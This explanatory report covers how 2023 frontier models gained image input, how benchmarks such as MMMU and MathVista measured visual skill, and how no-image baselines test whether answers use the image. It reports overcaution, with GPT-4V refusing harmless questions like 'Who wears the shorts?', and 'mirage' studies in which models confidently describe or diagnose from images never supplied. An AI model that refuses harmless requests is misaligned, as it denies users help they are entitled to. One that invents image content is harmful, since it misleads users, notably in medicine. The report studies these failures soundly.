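# Image input in the frontier models of 2023: what it changed in capability evaluation, and what it means for oversight

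## How frontier models came to accept images in 2023

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Before 2023, the widely used models, including ChatGPT, worked only with text. That year, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several academic groups released systems that also accept photographs, diagrams, screenshots and scanned pages. Some were frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers had built their tests and safety checks for text and now had to extend them to images.

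### Terms

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or sound. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) also includes models that return scores or labels, but the narrower definition fits the products of 2023. GPT-4V is OpenAI's name for the technology that adds vision to GPT-4 (OpenAI, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors*, 2023).

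The remaining terms come from testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it. Red-teaming is testing in which people try to make a model fail or cause harm. A refusal is a reply that declines a request. Developers measure refusals by sending the model requests it should decline and reporting the percentage it declines. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests, limits and safeguards. The central example for image input is OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, published on 25 September 2023.

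### From pixels to tokens

OpenAI did not disclose how GPT-4 processes images. Its technical report gives no details of the architecture, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. Any step-by-step explanation therefore has to rest on published designs of other models, and two are especially useful. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) describes a model from DeepMind, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) describes LLaVA, a simpler, open model from two American universities and Microsoft.

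A language model operates on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first replaces each text token with a vector of fixed length. It can also process an image if another component converts the image into vectors of that length.

The first step is to cut the picture up. Most current language models are transformers, a design that compares every item in its input with every other item (researchers call this self-attention), so the cost grows with the square of the number of items. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 112,896 pixels, which would mean some 12.7 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this by dividing the image into square patches and handling each patch as if it were a word. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches of P by P pixels, the number of patches is

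N = HW / P²

Patches 14 pixels wide divide the 336-pixel image into 24 along each side, or 576 in all. The number of pairs falls to about 332,000. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports this grid for LLaVA-1.5, which appeared in October 2023.

A vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position, because it would otherwise have no information about how the patches are arranged. Several layers of self-attention mix information between patches, so that the vector for a patch showing part of a wheel also carries information about the car around it. LLaVA reuses the encoder from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP was trained to predict whether a picture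 and a piece of text belong together.

CLIP's vectors do not fit the language model, which has its own vector length and its own arrangement of meanings. The third step, projection, converts them. In LLaVA it is a single multiplication:

H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output, W is a matrix of trainable numbers (no longer the image's width), and H contains the resulting image tokens, each as long as a word vector. An image token is a vector that represents one patch, and the language model processes it alongside word tokens.

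Joint processing comes next. The program places the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question in one sequence, and the language model generates its answer from the whole of it. Each new token of the answer has a probability that depends on the image, the question and the answer so far:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The output is ordinary text. The image tokens stay in the sequence during a conversation, so a user can ask a second question about the same photograph without uploading it again.

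Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze both the encoder and the language model and adjusted only the matrix W, using 595,000 captioned images. They compared this to building an image tokenizer to suit an existing language model. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen but adjusted both the matrix and the language model, using 158,000 examples of instructions and replies about images.

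In this design, the language model has no access to the pixels. If the encoder loses a detail, such as a small digit on a gauge, no later step can recover it. Capturing finer detail takes more pixels, and therefore more tokens. The original LLaVA worked at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 256 patches. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, raised the resolution to 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5, and training took about twice as long. This change alone raised the score on GQA, a benchmark of short questions about photographs, only from 50.3 to 51.4, and lowered the score on another benchmark, MM-Vet, by half a point. The encoder could go no higher than 336 pixels, so for larger pictures they cut the image into tiles, encoded each tile separately and added a shrunken copy of the whole for context. LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the family, uses up to five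 groups of 576 tokens, or 2,880 for one picture.

The details can differ a good deal between models. Flamingo's encoder, for example, is a convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across the image and produces a grid of features without first cutting the image into patches. A second component condenses that grid to 64 vectors, whatever the size of the image. Alayrac and colleagues inserted new layers between the existing layers of a frozen language model. These layers let the processing of each word draw on the visual vectors without placing them in the same sequence as the word tokens. Each new layer has a gate, which multiplies the layer's output by a number that starts at zero. At the start of training, the combined system therefore behaves exactly as the language model did alone, and visual information enters gradually as the gates open.

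We can only infer which of these designs GPT-4V uses. According to OpenAI's system card, the company first trained the model to predict the next word on a large collection of text and images, then tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer. This is consistent with a model that processes image tokens directly, but it doesn't reveal the encoder or the connecting parts. The price is another, weak clue. In November 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00765 for a picture of 1080 by 1080 pixels and $0.01 for a thousand input tokens, so the picture cost as much as 765 tokens. Dividing it into 14-pixel patches at full size would have produced about 5,900 tokens. OpenAI may have shrunk the picture, used larger patches or merged tokens, or it may have set the price on other grounds.

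### Classifiers, captioners and vision-language models

Several kinds of system take a photograph and return words, and people often confuse them.

An image classifier returns a label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built one by adding an extra vector to the sequence of patches and connecting that vector's final state to a layer with one output for each category. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their best model chose the right category 88.55% of the time. It could return only those categories. CLIP is more flexible because the user writes the candidate labels, but it still only selects the one on the list that best matches the picture. As Alayrac and colleagues pointed out, a program that only scores the match between a text and an image cannot write a caption or answer an open-ended question.

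In a captioning pipeline, one program describes a picture in words, and a language model works from the description without receiving the picture. Liu and colleagues used a variant of this to produce LLaVA's training examples. Their version of GPT-4 took only text, so they gave it existing captions of each photograph, along with a list of objects and the coordinates of a box around each one. One photograph showed people loading a car in an underground car park. Its five captions mentioned the vehicle, the luggage and the packing, and the boxes gave positions for a person, a backpack, a suitcase and other things. From these, GPT-4 wrote a dialogue in which an assistant states that the image features a black sport utility vehicle and explains the difficulty of fitting in all the bags. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to use the tone of an assistant looking at the picture, and a reader could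 easily think it had seen the picture. A question about the car's number plate would have shown that it had not, because none of the captions included the number.

Other systems in early 2023 used more elaborate pipelines that coordinated several models. Liu and colleagues list Visual ChatGPT and MM-REACT as examples and contrast them with their own single network.

A vision-language model, in the sense used here, receives the image tokens themselves. It can answer the question about the number plate if the encoder has preserved the characters, even if nobody thought to describe them. The difference also affects supervision. A pipeline passes the description between programs as plain text, which a developer can log, read and filter. Image tokens are lists of numbers, which a person cannot read in the same way.

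Google added another distinction when it launched its Gemini models at the end of the year. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 1.0 with Nano, Pro, and Ultra sizes* (2023) quotes the company describing the usual approach as "training separate components for different modalities and then stitching them together" and its own model as "natively multimodal". This distinction is about how a model is trained, and it differs from the one between pipelines and vision-language models. LLaVA, for example, is stitched together from an encoder and a language model that were developed separately, yet its language model processes image tokens directly. While launching Gemini, Google also claimed that its rivals' stitched-together designs struggle with complex reasoning.

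### The releases of 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that accepts images and text, but at first released only text input to the public. It held image input back while it studied the risks with a small group of testers, starting with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people. OpenAI states in the system card that the model had already finished training in 2022, so at least almost nine months passed between the end of training and the point when ordinary ChatGPT users could upload a picture.

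In the meantime, LLaVA came out in April as an open model, with its code, data and trained weights free to download. By October, the LLaVA-1.5 paper could compare its model with several similar systems, including InstructBLIP, IDEFICS and Qwen-VL. The same paper reports that training took about 1.2 million publicly available examples and roughly one day on a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Those figures exclude the training of the encoder and the language model, which others had already done. Still, a university laboratory could add image input to an existing language model in about a day, and one company's decision to wait could not keep the capability from becoming available.

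Google and Microsoft brought image input to a mass audience before OpenAI did. Google's chatbot, Bard, began accepting images on 13 July, at first only in English. *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) attributed the feature to Google Lens, Google's existing tool for searching with a camera. It did not explain whether Bard's language model received image tokens or text produced by Lens, so the first version of the feature may have been closer to a pipeline.

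Microsoft followed five days later with Visual Search in Bing Chat. According to Microsoft's *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023), the feature used OpenAI's GPT-4 and let anyone upload images and search the web for related content. The announcement does not explain how Microsoft divided the work between GPT-4 and its own search technology. If GPT-4 processed the uploaded images itself, the public was using its vision almost ten weeks before OpenAI published the system card for it.

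That card appeared on 25 September, the day OpenAI announced image input for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) specifies that Plus and Enterprise subscribers would get the feature over the following two weeks, with limits on the system's statements about people in photographs. The announcement names multimodal versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the models behind the feature, although GPT-4V soon became the usual name in public discussion.

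Developers had been able to build products on the text version of GPT-4 since July. OpenAI added image input to its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) at its first developer conference, which Microsoft dates to 6 November. OpenAI labelled the model a preview and suggested uses such as writing captions, analysing photographs and reading documents with figures. Outside researchers with a paid account could then use a program to send GPT-4V thousands of test images, instead of uploading them by hand in the chat window.

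Google announced Gemini on 6 December in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google's *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (2023) presents it as a model "built from the ground up to be multimodal", able to work across text, images, audio, video and code. But the version of Gemini Pro that Bard users received that day accepted only text prompts. Google's *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* described other modalities as "coming soon", and Google put off Ultra's arrival in Bard until early the next year. OpenAI had likewise announced GPT-4's image input in March before the public could use it.

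By 2026 image input had become a standard feature of frontier models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer documentation for its most capable model, lists text and images as inputs and text as output, the same combination OpenAI announced for GPT-4 in March 2023. Vo wrote in 2026 that a machine handling pictures and language together was routine, though it would have sounded strange not long before.

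## What the image benchmarks of 2023 measured

Visual capability is a model's ability to answer correctly when the answer depends on what an image shows. It covers several skills, and the main tests of 2023 reached them unevenly:

- Recognising objects and scenes. Captioning sets such as Nocaps and Flickr30K ask for a description of a photograph, and VQAv2 asks short questions about one.
- Reading text in an image. OCR-VQA asks about the words on book covers.
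- Locating things. RefCOCO supplies a phrase and asks which object in the picture fits it. Many GQA questions depend on what stands to the left or right of something else.
- Applying expert knowledge to a diagram, such as working out a current from a circuit drawing. This is the main business of MMMU, a collection of university-level questions.
- Reasoning over several images. Few tests reached this skill. Even in MMMU, only 854 of 11,550 questions come with more than one image.

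A high score in one skill is weak evidence about the others. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports that CogVLM, an open model that had reached 85% on VQAv2 and 93% on RefCOCO, scored 30.1% on the MMMU benchmark, where random guessing scores 23.9%. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4V also had gaps. It answered all 20 OCR-VQA questions correctly but failed all 20 tasks in reading Chinese text from pictures. When asked for ten differences between two similar drawings, it listed ten, but only three were real.

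### GPT-4's exams with and without images

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people and published its scores with and without images. For the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI either included the images in the prompt or replaced each one with the word IMAGE and a meaningless filename. The score without images is a no-image baseline, which is a model's score on a visual test when the tester withholds the images.

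| Exam | With images | Without images | Difference in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission, mathematics) | 163 of 170 | 157 of 170 | +6 of 40 |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission, reading and vocabulary) | 169 of 170 | 166 of 170 | +3 of 40 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 60 of 150 | 48 of 150 | +2 of 25 |
| AMC 10 (the same, for younger pupils) | 30 of 150 | 36 of 150 | −1 of 25 |
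| USNCO (chemistry olympiad, local round) | 36 of 60 | 38 of 60 | −2 of 60 |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's scoring rules and percentages. For example, OpenAI computed the GRE score by multiplying the share of right answers by 40 and adding 130, so a score of 163 means 33 right answers out of 40, and 157 means 27.

Converted into questions, most of the differences are tiny. A rough guide to the luck in a test score is its standard error,

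SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. For the AMC 12, with p = 0.4 and n = 25, this comes to nearly 10 percentage points, or about two and a half questions. The gain of two questions is smaller than that, and so are the losses on the AMC 10 and USNCO when measured the same way. The GRE Quantitative gain is more substantial, at 15 percentage points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 9.5 points, which leaves the gain at 1.6 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually ask for. A comparison question by question would be more sensitive, because both runs used the same questions, but OpenAI published only totals.

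GRE Verbal is a useful check because pictures should hardly matter in a test of reading and vocabulary. Even so, the score with images was three questions higher. Some of the difference may be chance, since the model's explanations involved random sampling, and some may come from the procedure. OpenAI discovered afterwards that it had extracted the answer letters differently in several runs, including the GRE and USNCO runs without images, though it believed the effect was minimal. In GRE Quantitative, 35% of the questions were in the training data. On the rest, the estimated scores are 165 with images and 161 without, so the gap shrinks from six points to four.

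Many exam scores were the same with and without image input, and several could not have differed. The bar exam contained no images. For free-response questions and the whole biology olympiad, OpenAI's staff used a single score for both conditions and described the pictures in words, so the model did not have to interpret the images itself.

Even a model with excellent vision would have gained little on papers made up mostly of text. If f is the share of questions with pictures, and image input raises accuracy on those questions from a₀ to a₁, then

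gain in exam score = f × (a₁ − a₀)

If a tenth of an exam's questions have pictures and accuracy on them rises from 25% to 75%, the exam score rises by five percentage points, or two questions in 40. OpenAI concluded that vision had relatively little effect on most of the exams, which is fair as a description of overall scores. Measuring how well GPT-4 reads diagrams would require separate scores for the questions that have them.

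### What chosen examples can show

OpenAI's report also contains seven worked examples of image input. In one, GPT-4 reads two values from a chart of meat consumption, 79.84 and 69.62 grams, and adds them correctly. In another, it explains that a man is ironing clothes on the roof of a moving taxi. OpenAI presented all seven as successes. At least two of the pictures came from public websites, so the training data may have included them or discussions of them.

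Yang, Li and colleagues at Microsoft used the same method on a far larger scale in *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), a survey of GPT-4V that runs to more than 160 pages. They tested the model on photographs, charts, medical scans, screenshots and many other images, and printed its replies. To reduce the chance that the model had already seen the material, they looked for pictures that were not online or that dated from after April 2023. The survey includes failures as well as successes, and it gave other researchers a long list of abilities to measure.

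It could not supply the measurements. An example of success proves that the model can do the task at least once. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that gets a task right one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The same arithmetic applies to failures. A reader can estimate the model's success rate only from a fixed sample of questions chosen before anyone has seen the answers. Wu and colleagues built a set of 656 test items partly because they believed nobody had yet studied GPT-4V's performance quantitatively.

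### Why older scoring methods failed on chat models

Wu and colleagues ran into a different problem, which was that the standard scoring programs could not handle GPT-4V's answers. The usual measure for captions, CIDEr, compares a model's caption with short ones written by people. It looks for words, and runs of up to four words, that the captions share, and it gives more weight to rare ones. The common implementation then multiplies the result by a penalty for length:

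penalty = exp(−(l − r)² / 2σ²)

Here l is the length of the model's caption, r is the length of the human one, and σ is 6. A caption 20 words longer than the human one keeps about 0.4% of its score.

GPT-4V's CIDEr scores were close to zero on both captioning sets, Nocaps and Flickr30K. Yet when Wu and colleagues judged the captions themselves, they accepted 17 of GPT-4V's 20 on Nocaps and 19 of 20 on Flickr30K, compared with 15 and 17 from Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model. The two models wrote very different captions for a test photograph of a bride, which the human caption describes as "A bride in her wedding gown holding a bouquet." Qwen-VL-Chat wrote one similar sentence, while GPT-4V wrote over a hundred words on the beading of the gown, the veil, the white roses, the guests and the stone wall behind them.

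SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention. On Flickr30K, GPT-4V had a SPICE score of 15.2, below Qwen-VL-Chat's 17.3. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4V wrote shorter captions and its score rose to 17.5. The evaluators' own rating stayed at 19 out of 20, so the SPICE score seems to have risen because the captions were shorter.

Question answering had the same problem. When asked what kind of watercraft was underneath an aeroplane, GPT-4V replied in a sentence that they were sailboats. The official answer was "sailboat", so a program that accepts only an exact match would mark that reply wrong.

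| Test | GPT-4V, judged by people | GPT-4V, scored by program | Qwen-VL-Chat, judged by people | Qwen-VL-Chat, scored by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 16 of 20 | 0% | 15 of 20 | 85% |
| OCR-VQA | 20 of 20 | 0% | 19 of 20 | 70% |
| GQA | 11 of 20 | 10% | 15 of 20 | 40% |
| ScienceQA | 17 of 20 | 85% | 14 of 20 | 70% |

Twenty questions per test are too few to rank the two models, but they are enough to show a problem with the program's scoring, because chance cannot explain why it marked 20 answers wrong that people had marked right. On ScienceQA, which is multiple-choice, people and the program agreed exactly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune their prompts carefully and that asking for one-word answers might have helped.

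On GQA, GPT-4V did worse even by human judgment, partly because it declined to answer four of the 20 questions, including "Who wears the shorts?" OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, and this training apparently made it refuse that harmless question too. GPT-4V got 11 of the 16 questions it answered right, or 69%, against 75% for Qwen-VL-Chat on all 20. Refusals therefore account for a good part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4V got 16 right. When a benchmark counts refusals as errors, its total score combines the effects of the developer's policy and the model's ability to interpret images, with no way to separate them.

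Later work reached similar conclusions about captions. *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (2024) warns that a low CIDEr score may reflect a difference in sentence structure rather than a fault in the caption, so it used GPT-4V to grade captions instead. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) had already tested GPT-4V as a grader on 100 image-caption pairs and found that its ratings correlated significantly with those of human experts. *Perception in Reflection* (2025) describes a grading prompt that needs no human captions and allots 40 points for authenticity, 20 each for correctness and detail, and 10 each for coherence and completeness.

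A model can grade thousands of long answers, which people cannot do cheaply. But if the grader misreads a picture the same way as the model it grades, it will accept the error. Agreement with experts on 100 pairs doesn't rule that out.

### MMBench, MM-Vet and MathVista

Several new benchmarks for chat models appeared in 2023. MMBench, which Yuan Liu, Haodong Duan and colleagues released in July, uses about 3,000 multiple-choice questions instead of free-form captions. It sorts the questions into 20 abilities, so a developer can see where a model is weak. To guard against guessing, the tester asks each question several times with the options in a different order, and the model gets credit only if it chooses correctly every time. A model guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right once but only about a 0.4% chance of being right four times in a row, and a model that always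 picks the first option scores nothing.

MM-Vet, by Weihao Yu and colleagues, kept free-form answers, which GPT-4 scores from 0 to 1 by comparing each with a reference answer. The benchmark added questions that often combine several skills from among recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, writing and arithmetic, as when a user asks for the total of the prices on a sign. It has only 218 questions, so small differences in score reflect very few of them. The half-point that LLaVA-1.5 lost on MM-Vet when its resolution went up corresponds to about one question.

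Pan Lu and colleagues built MathVista to test mathematics presented visually, in plots of functions, geometry figures, tables and puzzles. It contains 6,141 problems, most taken from existing datasets. On the main test subset, GPT-4V solved 49.9% of the problems and human participants solved 60.3%. Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to require both specialist knowledge and long reasoning. They consider MMBench and MM-Vet largely tests of basic perception, which need neither, and describe MathVista's questions as visually challenging but confined to one subject.

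### MMMU

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) has 11,550 questions from 30 university subjects and 183 subfields. The subjects fall under six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. The questions use 30 types of image, including photographs, paintings, tables, charts, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures.

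Yue and colleagues started from a list of common university majors and kept those in which pictures regularly carry information. They dropped law and linguistics because they could not find enough suitable questions. More than 50 students, including some of the researchers, then collected questions from textbooks, lecture material and websites, and wrote some of their own. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers, the students favoured questions whose answers appeared elsewhere, for instance at the back of the book. This produced about 13,000 questions. The team removed duplicates, corrected typing errors and discarded the easiest tenth.

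About 94% of the final questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer. The researchers set aside 150 questions as examples for prompts and 900 for validation, leaving 10,500 for the test.

Each model received the questions without worked examples. A program searched the reply for the chosen option, number or phrase, so that a long explanation would not count against the model as it had on the older tests. If the program found no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picked an option at random, so a refusal could earn a mark by luck.

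The headline figure in *MMMU* is micro-averaged accuracy, which counts every question equally. Technology and engineering has 2,784 test questions and the humanities and social sciences only 947, so the engineering result counts almost three times as much. GPT-4V scored 41.7% in technology and engineering and 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences. Its overall score was 55.7%, but it would have been 59.9% if the six disciplines had counted equally. The paper's abstract reports a score of 59% for Google's Gemini Ultra.

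For a human comparison, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 final-year students, three for each subject, who each answered the 30 validation questions in their field. The students could use textbooks but not the internet. Their lowest, middle and highest overall results were 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the same 900 questions. "Expert" therefore means a good undergraduate with a textbook, working in a single subject, while the model had to cover all 30.

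GPT-4V's lead over the open models of the time shrank as questions got harder. On easy questions it scored 76.1%, against about 41% for the best open model in that comparison. On hard ones it scored 31.2%, against 29.4% for the best open model. The open models did fairly well on photographs and paintings, which are common in training data, but all models did badly on geometric shapes, sheet music and chemical structures, and some scored close to chance.

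Yue and colleagues also tested whether a language model could answer MMMU questions from a description of the image instead of the image itself. Giving Vicuna, an open language model, captions written by LLaVA-1.5 raised its score from 31.0% to 32.7%. Text extracted from the images by a separate program helped about as little. Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that MMMU requires interpreting image and text together. The result is weaker evidence against replacing images with captions than it seems, because LLaVA-1.5 itself scored only about 34% on the test, and captions from a better model might have helped more.

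To see where GPT-4V went wrong, specialists examined 150 of its errors, chosen at random, and assigned each a root cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Perception | 35% |
| Lack of knowledge | 29% |
| Reasoning | 26% |
| Misunderstanding the text | 6% |
| Refusal to answer | 3% |
| Mistake in the benchmark's own answer | 2% |
| Failure to extract the answer from the reply | 1% |

The boundary between perception and knowledge is partly a matter of definition. In one case, GPT-4V detected the double circles in a computer-science diagram but did not interpret them as marking states in which the machine accepts its input. The specialists classed this as lack of knowledge. They classed an error as perceptual when the model misjudged something anyone could see, such as the order of items from left to right. GPT-4V also tended to rely on text more than images. Given a political cartoon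 that portrayed the United States as a saviour, it answered from general associations with imperialism rather than from the picture.

With 150 cases, each of the larger shares has a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points, so the order of the top three causes is uncertain. But GPT-4V got 44% of the test questions wrong, and if about a third of those errors were perceptual, it missed around one question in six because it misread the image. It would have missed the others even if it had read every image correctly. An MMMU score combines perception, knowledge and reasoning, and a model can raise it by improving any of them.

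### Scores in 2026

The 2023 scores are now out of date. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU that leaves out questions models could answer without the picture. On the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on 1 September 2026 with 90.64%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because the scores no longer distinguish between them.

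Developers have also moved away from it. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had a section on MMMU-Pro, but the May card for Opus 4.8 has none. One reason may be contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. *Section 6*, a set of third-party notes on the card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out because it could not resolve that concern. A score of 90% may therefore reflect some memorising as well as great skill, in unknown proportions.

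Newer tests focus on charts, scientific figures and screens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the following results, averaged over five runs. The model used adaptive thinking, in which it decides how long to reason before answering, at the maximum effort setting. Anthropic ran each test both without tools and with Python, which let the model write and run code.

| Test | What it asks for | No tools | With Python |
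|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 questions on charts from 157 varied sources, some of them unanswerable | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| ChartMuseum | 1,162 questions that need visual comparison as well as the chart's text | 75.8% | 89.7% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | 181 questions on figures from biology papers | 80.4% | 87.3% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 1,000 questions on charts from scientific papers | 80.5% | 89.9% |
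| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 tasks of finding a button or other element in a screenshot | 82.3% | 87.9% |

ScreenSpot-Pro tests location far more precisely than GQA's questions about left and right, because its targets cover on average less than 0.1% of the screen. ChartQAPro gave the lowest scores, which suggests that untidy everyday charts, and questions with no answer in the chart, are still difficult for models. CharXiv, by contrast, leaves little room for higher scores. Mythos Preview scored 92.5% on it with Python, and Anthropic attributes part of the remaining 7.5% to wrong answer keys and unanswerable questions.

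These figures come from the developer, and the grading varies by benchmark. ChartQAPro grades answers by fixed rules. For ChartMuseum, Anthropic replaced the usual grader, an OpenAI model, with its own Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the result is not strictly comparable with scores from elsewhere. Small changes between models also call for caution. Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% on FigQA without tools, and the rise to 80.4% is only two more right answers out of 181. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, so the table does not show the current limit.

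On ChartMuseum, Python added 13.9 points to Opus 4.8's score, more than the step from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 did (5.5 points without tools and 3.8 with them). Python probably helps because code can crop and enlarge part of a chart, which gives a small detail more image tokens, or measure colours and distances directly. When the model uses code this way, the score without tools better reflects how well it reads the image as supplied, because the score with Python also depends on the software.

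## Whether a correct answer shows that the model used the image

A model relies on an image if removing or replacing the image would change how likely the model is to give each possible answer. A correct answer doesn't show this, because the model may have based it on the wording of the question, the list of options or general knowledge.

The standard check is the no-image baseline, which OpenAI published for GPT-4's exams. Subtracting it from the normal score gives the gain from the images:

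image gain = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

The gain is the share of questions the model gets right only with the image, minus the share it gets right only without it. Questions it answers correctly both times add nothing, even though the model may have used the image for some of them. Apart from random variation, the share of questions on which the image made a difference is therefore at least as large as the gain.

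### GPT-4 on medical exam questions

In October 2023, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues reported an early comparison of this kind in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT Multimodal Analysis on USMLE Questions*. They tested GPT-4 on 55 sample questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, all of which came with a picture. They asked each question twice, in separate chats. One prompt included the image, and the other said the image was missing and asked for the best answer from the remaining information.

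GPT-4 answered 44 questions correctly with the images (80%) and 36 without them (65%). The researchers' significance test gave p = 0.089, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if the images made no difference, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

That test treats the two runs as though they used different questions. In fact they used the same ones, and no question went from right to wrong when GPT-4 received the image. Eight results changed, all for the better. If the images made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability of all eight going the same way would be

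2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

This calculation gives fairly strong evidence that the images helped, although the difference between the two prompts may explain some of the improvement.

Of the 44 questions that GPT-4 answered correctly with the image, it also answered 36 correctly when the image was removed. Sorin and colleagues noticed that some questions described the picture in words or gave enough clinical detail for a diagnosis, and that in other cases the model chose the most probable answer. The image made more difference on the 15 graph questions, of which GPT-4 answered six correctly with the graph and three from the text alone. The questions were also freely available online, so they may have been in the model's training data.

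### Removing the questions that text can answer

The problem is older than chat models. In 2017, the researchers who built VQAv2 found that a model with no visual input got 67% of yes/no questions right, according to *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), an unsigned blog post.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove the questions in MMMU that a model could answer without the image. The researchers gave each question, without its image, to four open text-only language models ten times, and required an answer even when a model responded that it needed the image. They counted a question as answerable by a model if it was right more than five times, and discarded every question that at least three of the four models could answer. One of their examples is a question about a cartoon of the Grange, an American farmers' organisation. It asks which group gave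 the Grange its strongest support, and a text-only model correctly chose western farmers from its knowledge of history.

The team drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 in each of the 30 subjects. Experts then raised the number of options from four to ten, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 helped to write and filter the new ones. The experts also dropped 70 more questions that had little to do with their images, which left 1,730. The team made a second version of each question, in which the text and picture appear together in a single screenshot or photograph. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ten-option version and the screenshot version.

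*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) used a filter based on the one in MMStar, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in 2024. The project took 43 benchmarks, ran several open models without images on most of them, and removed a question if the models' average score on it was at least two-thirds. A second filter removed questions that every model got right under normal conditions. Together, the two filters removed 115,916 of 386,324 questions, or 30%, so the no-image filter alone removed at most 30%.

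How well a filter of this kind works depends on the models used to run it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives an example from legal multiple-choice tests, which involve no images. The researchers hid the question and showed a model only the options. They filtered the test until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the remaining items, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. The models used for MMMU-Pro's filter date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model may well answer questions that they could not.

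### Images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested several of the leading models of 2025 for mirages, which they define as confident descriptions of images that nobody supplied. A mirage is different from a misreading of an image that is present, and the filters do not check for it.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays to number plates and paintings. Each question refers to an image, but the message contains only text, with no hint that anything is missing. A second model, GPT-5, judges whether the reply mentions the missing image or expresses any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that do neither.

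The frontier models in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The prompt strongly affected how often models produced mirages. Researchers often tell a model to base its answers on the visual evidence, because this improves scores when images are present. With that instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models produced them less often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the API, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of the difference.

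Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without attaching any images. The model reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. The prompt listed one attachment and asked for a diagnosis, which presumably pushed the model towards disease. But a real system could send much the same prompt if an upload failed after the software had recorded an attachment.

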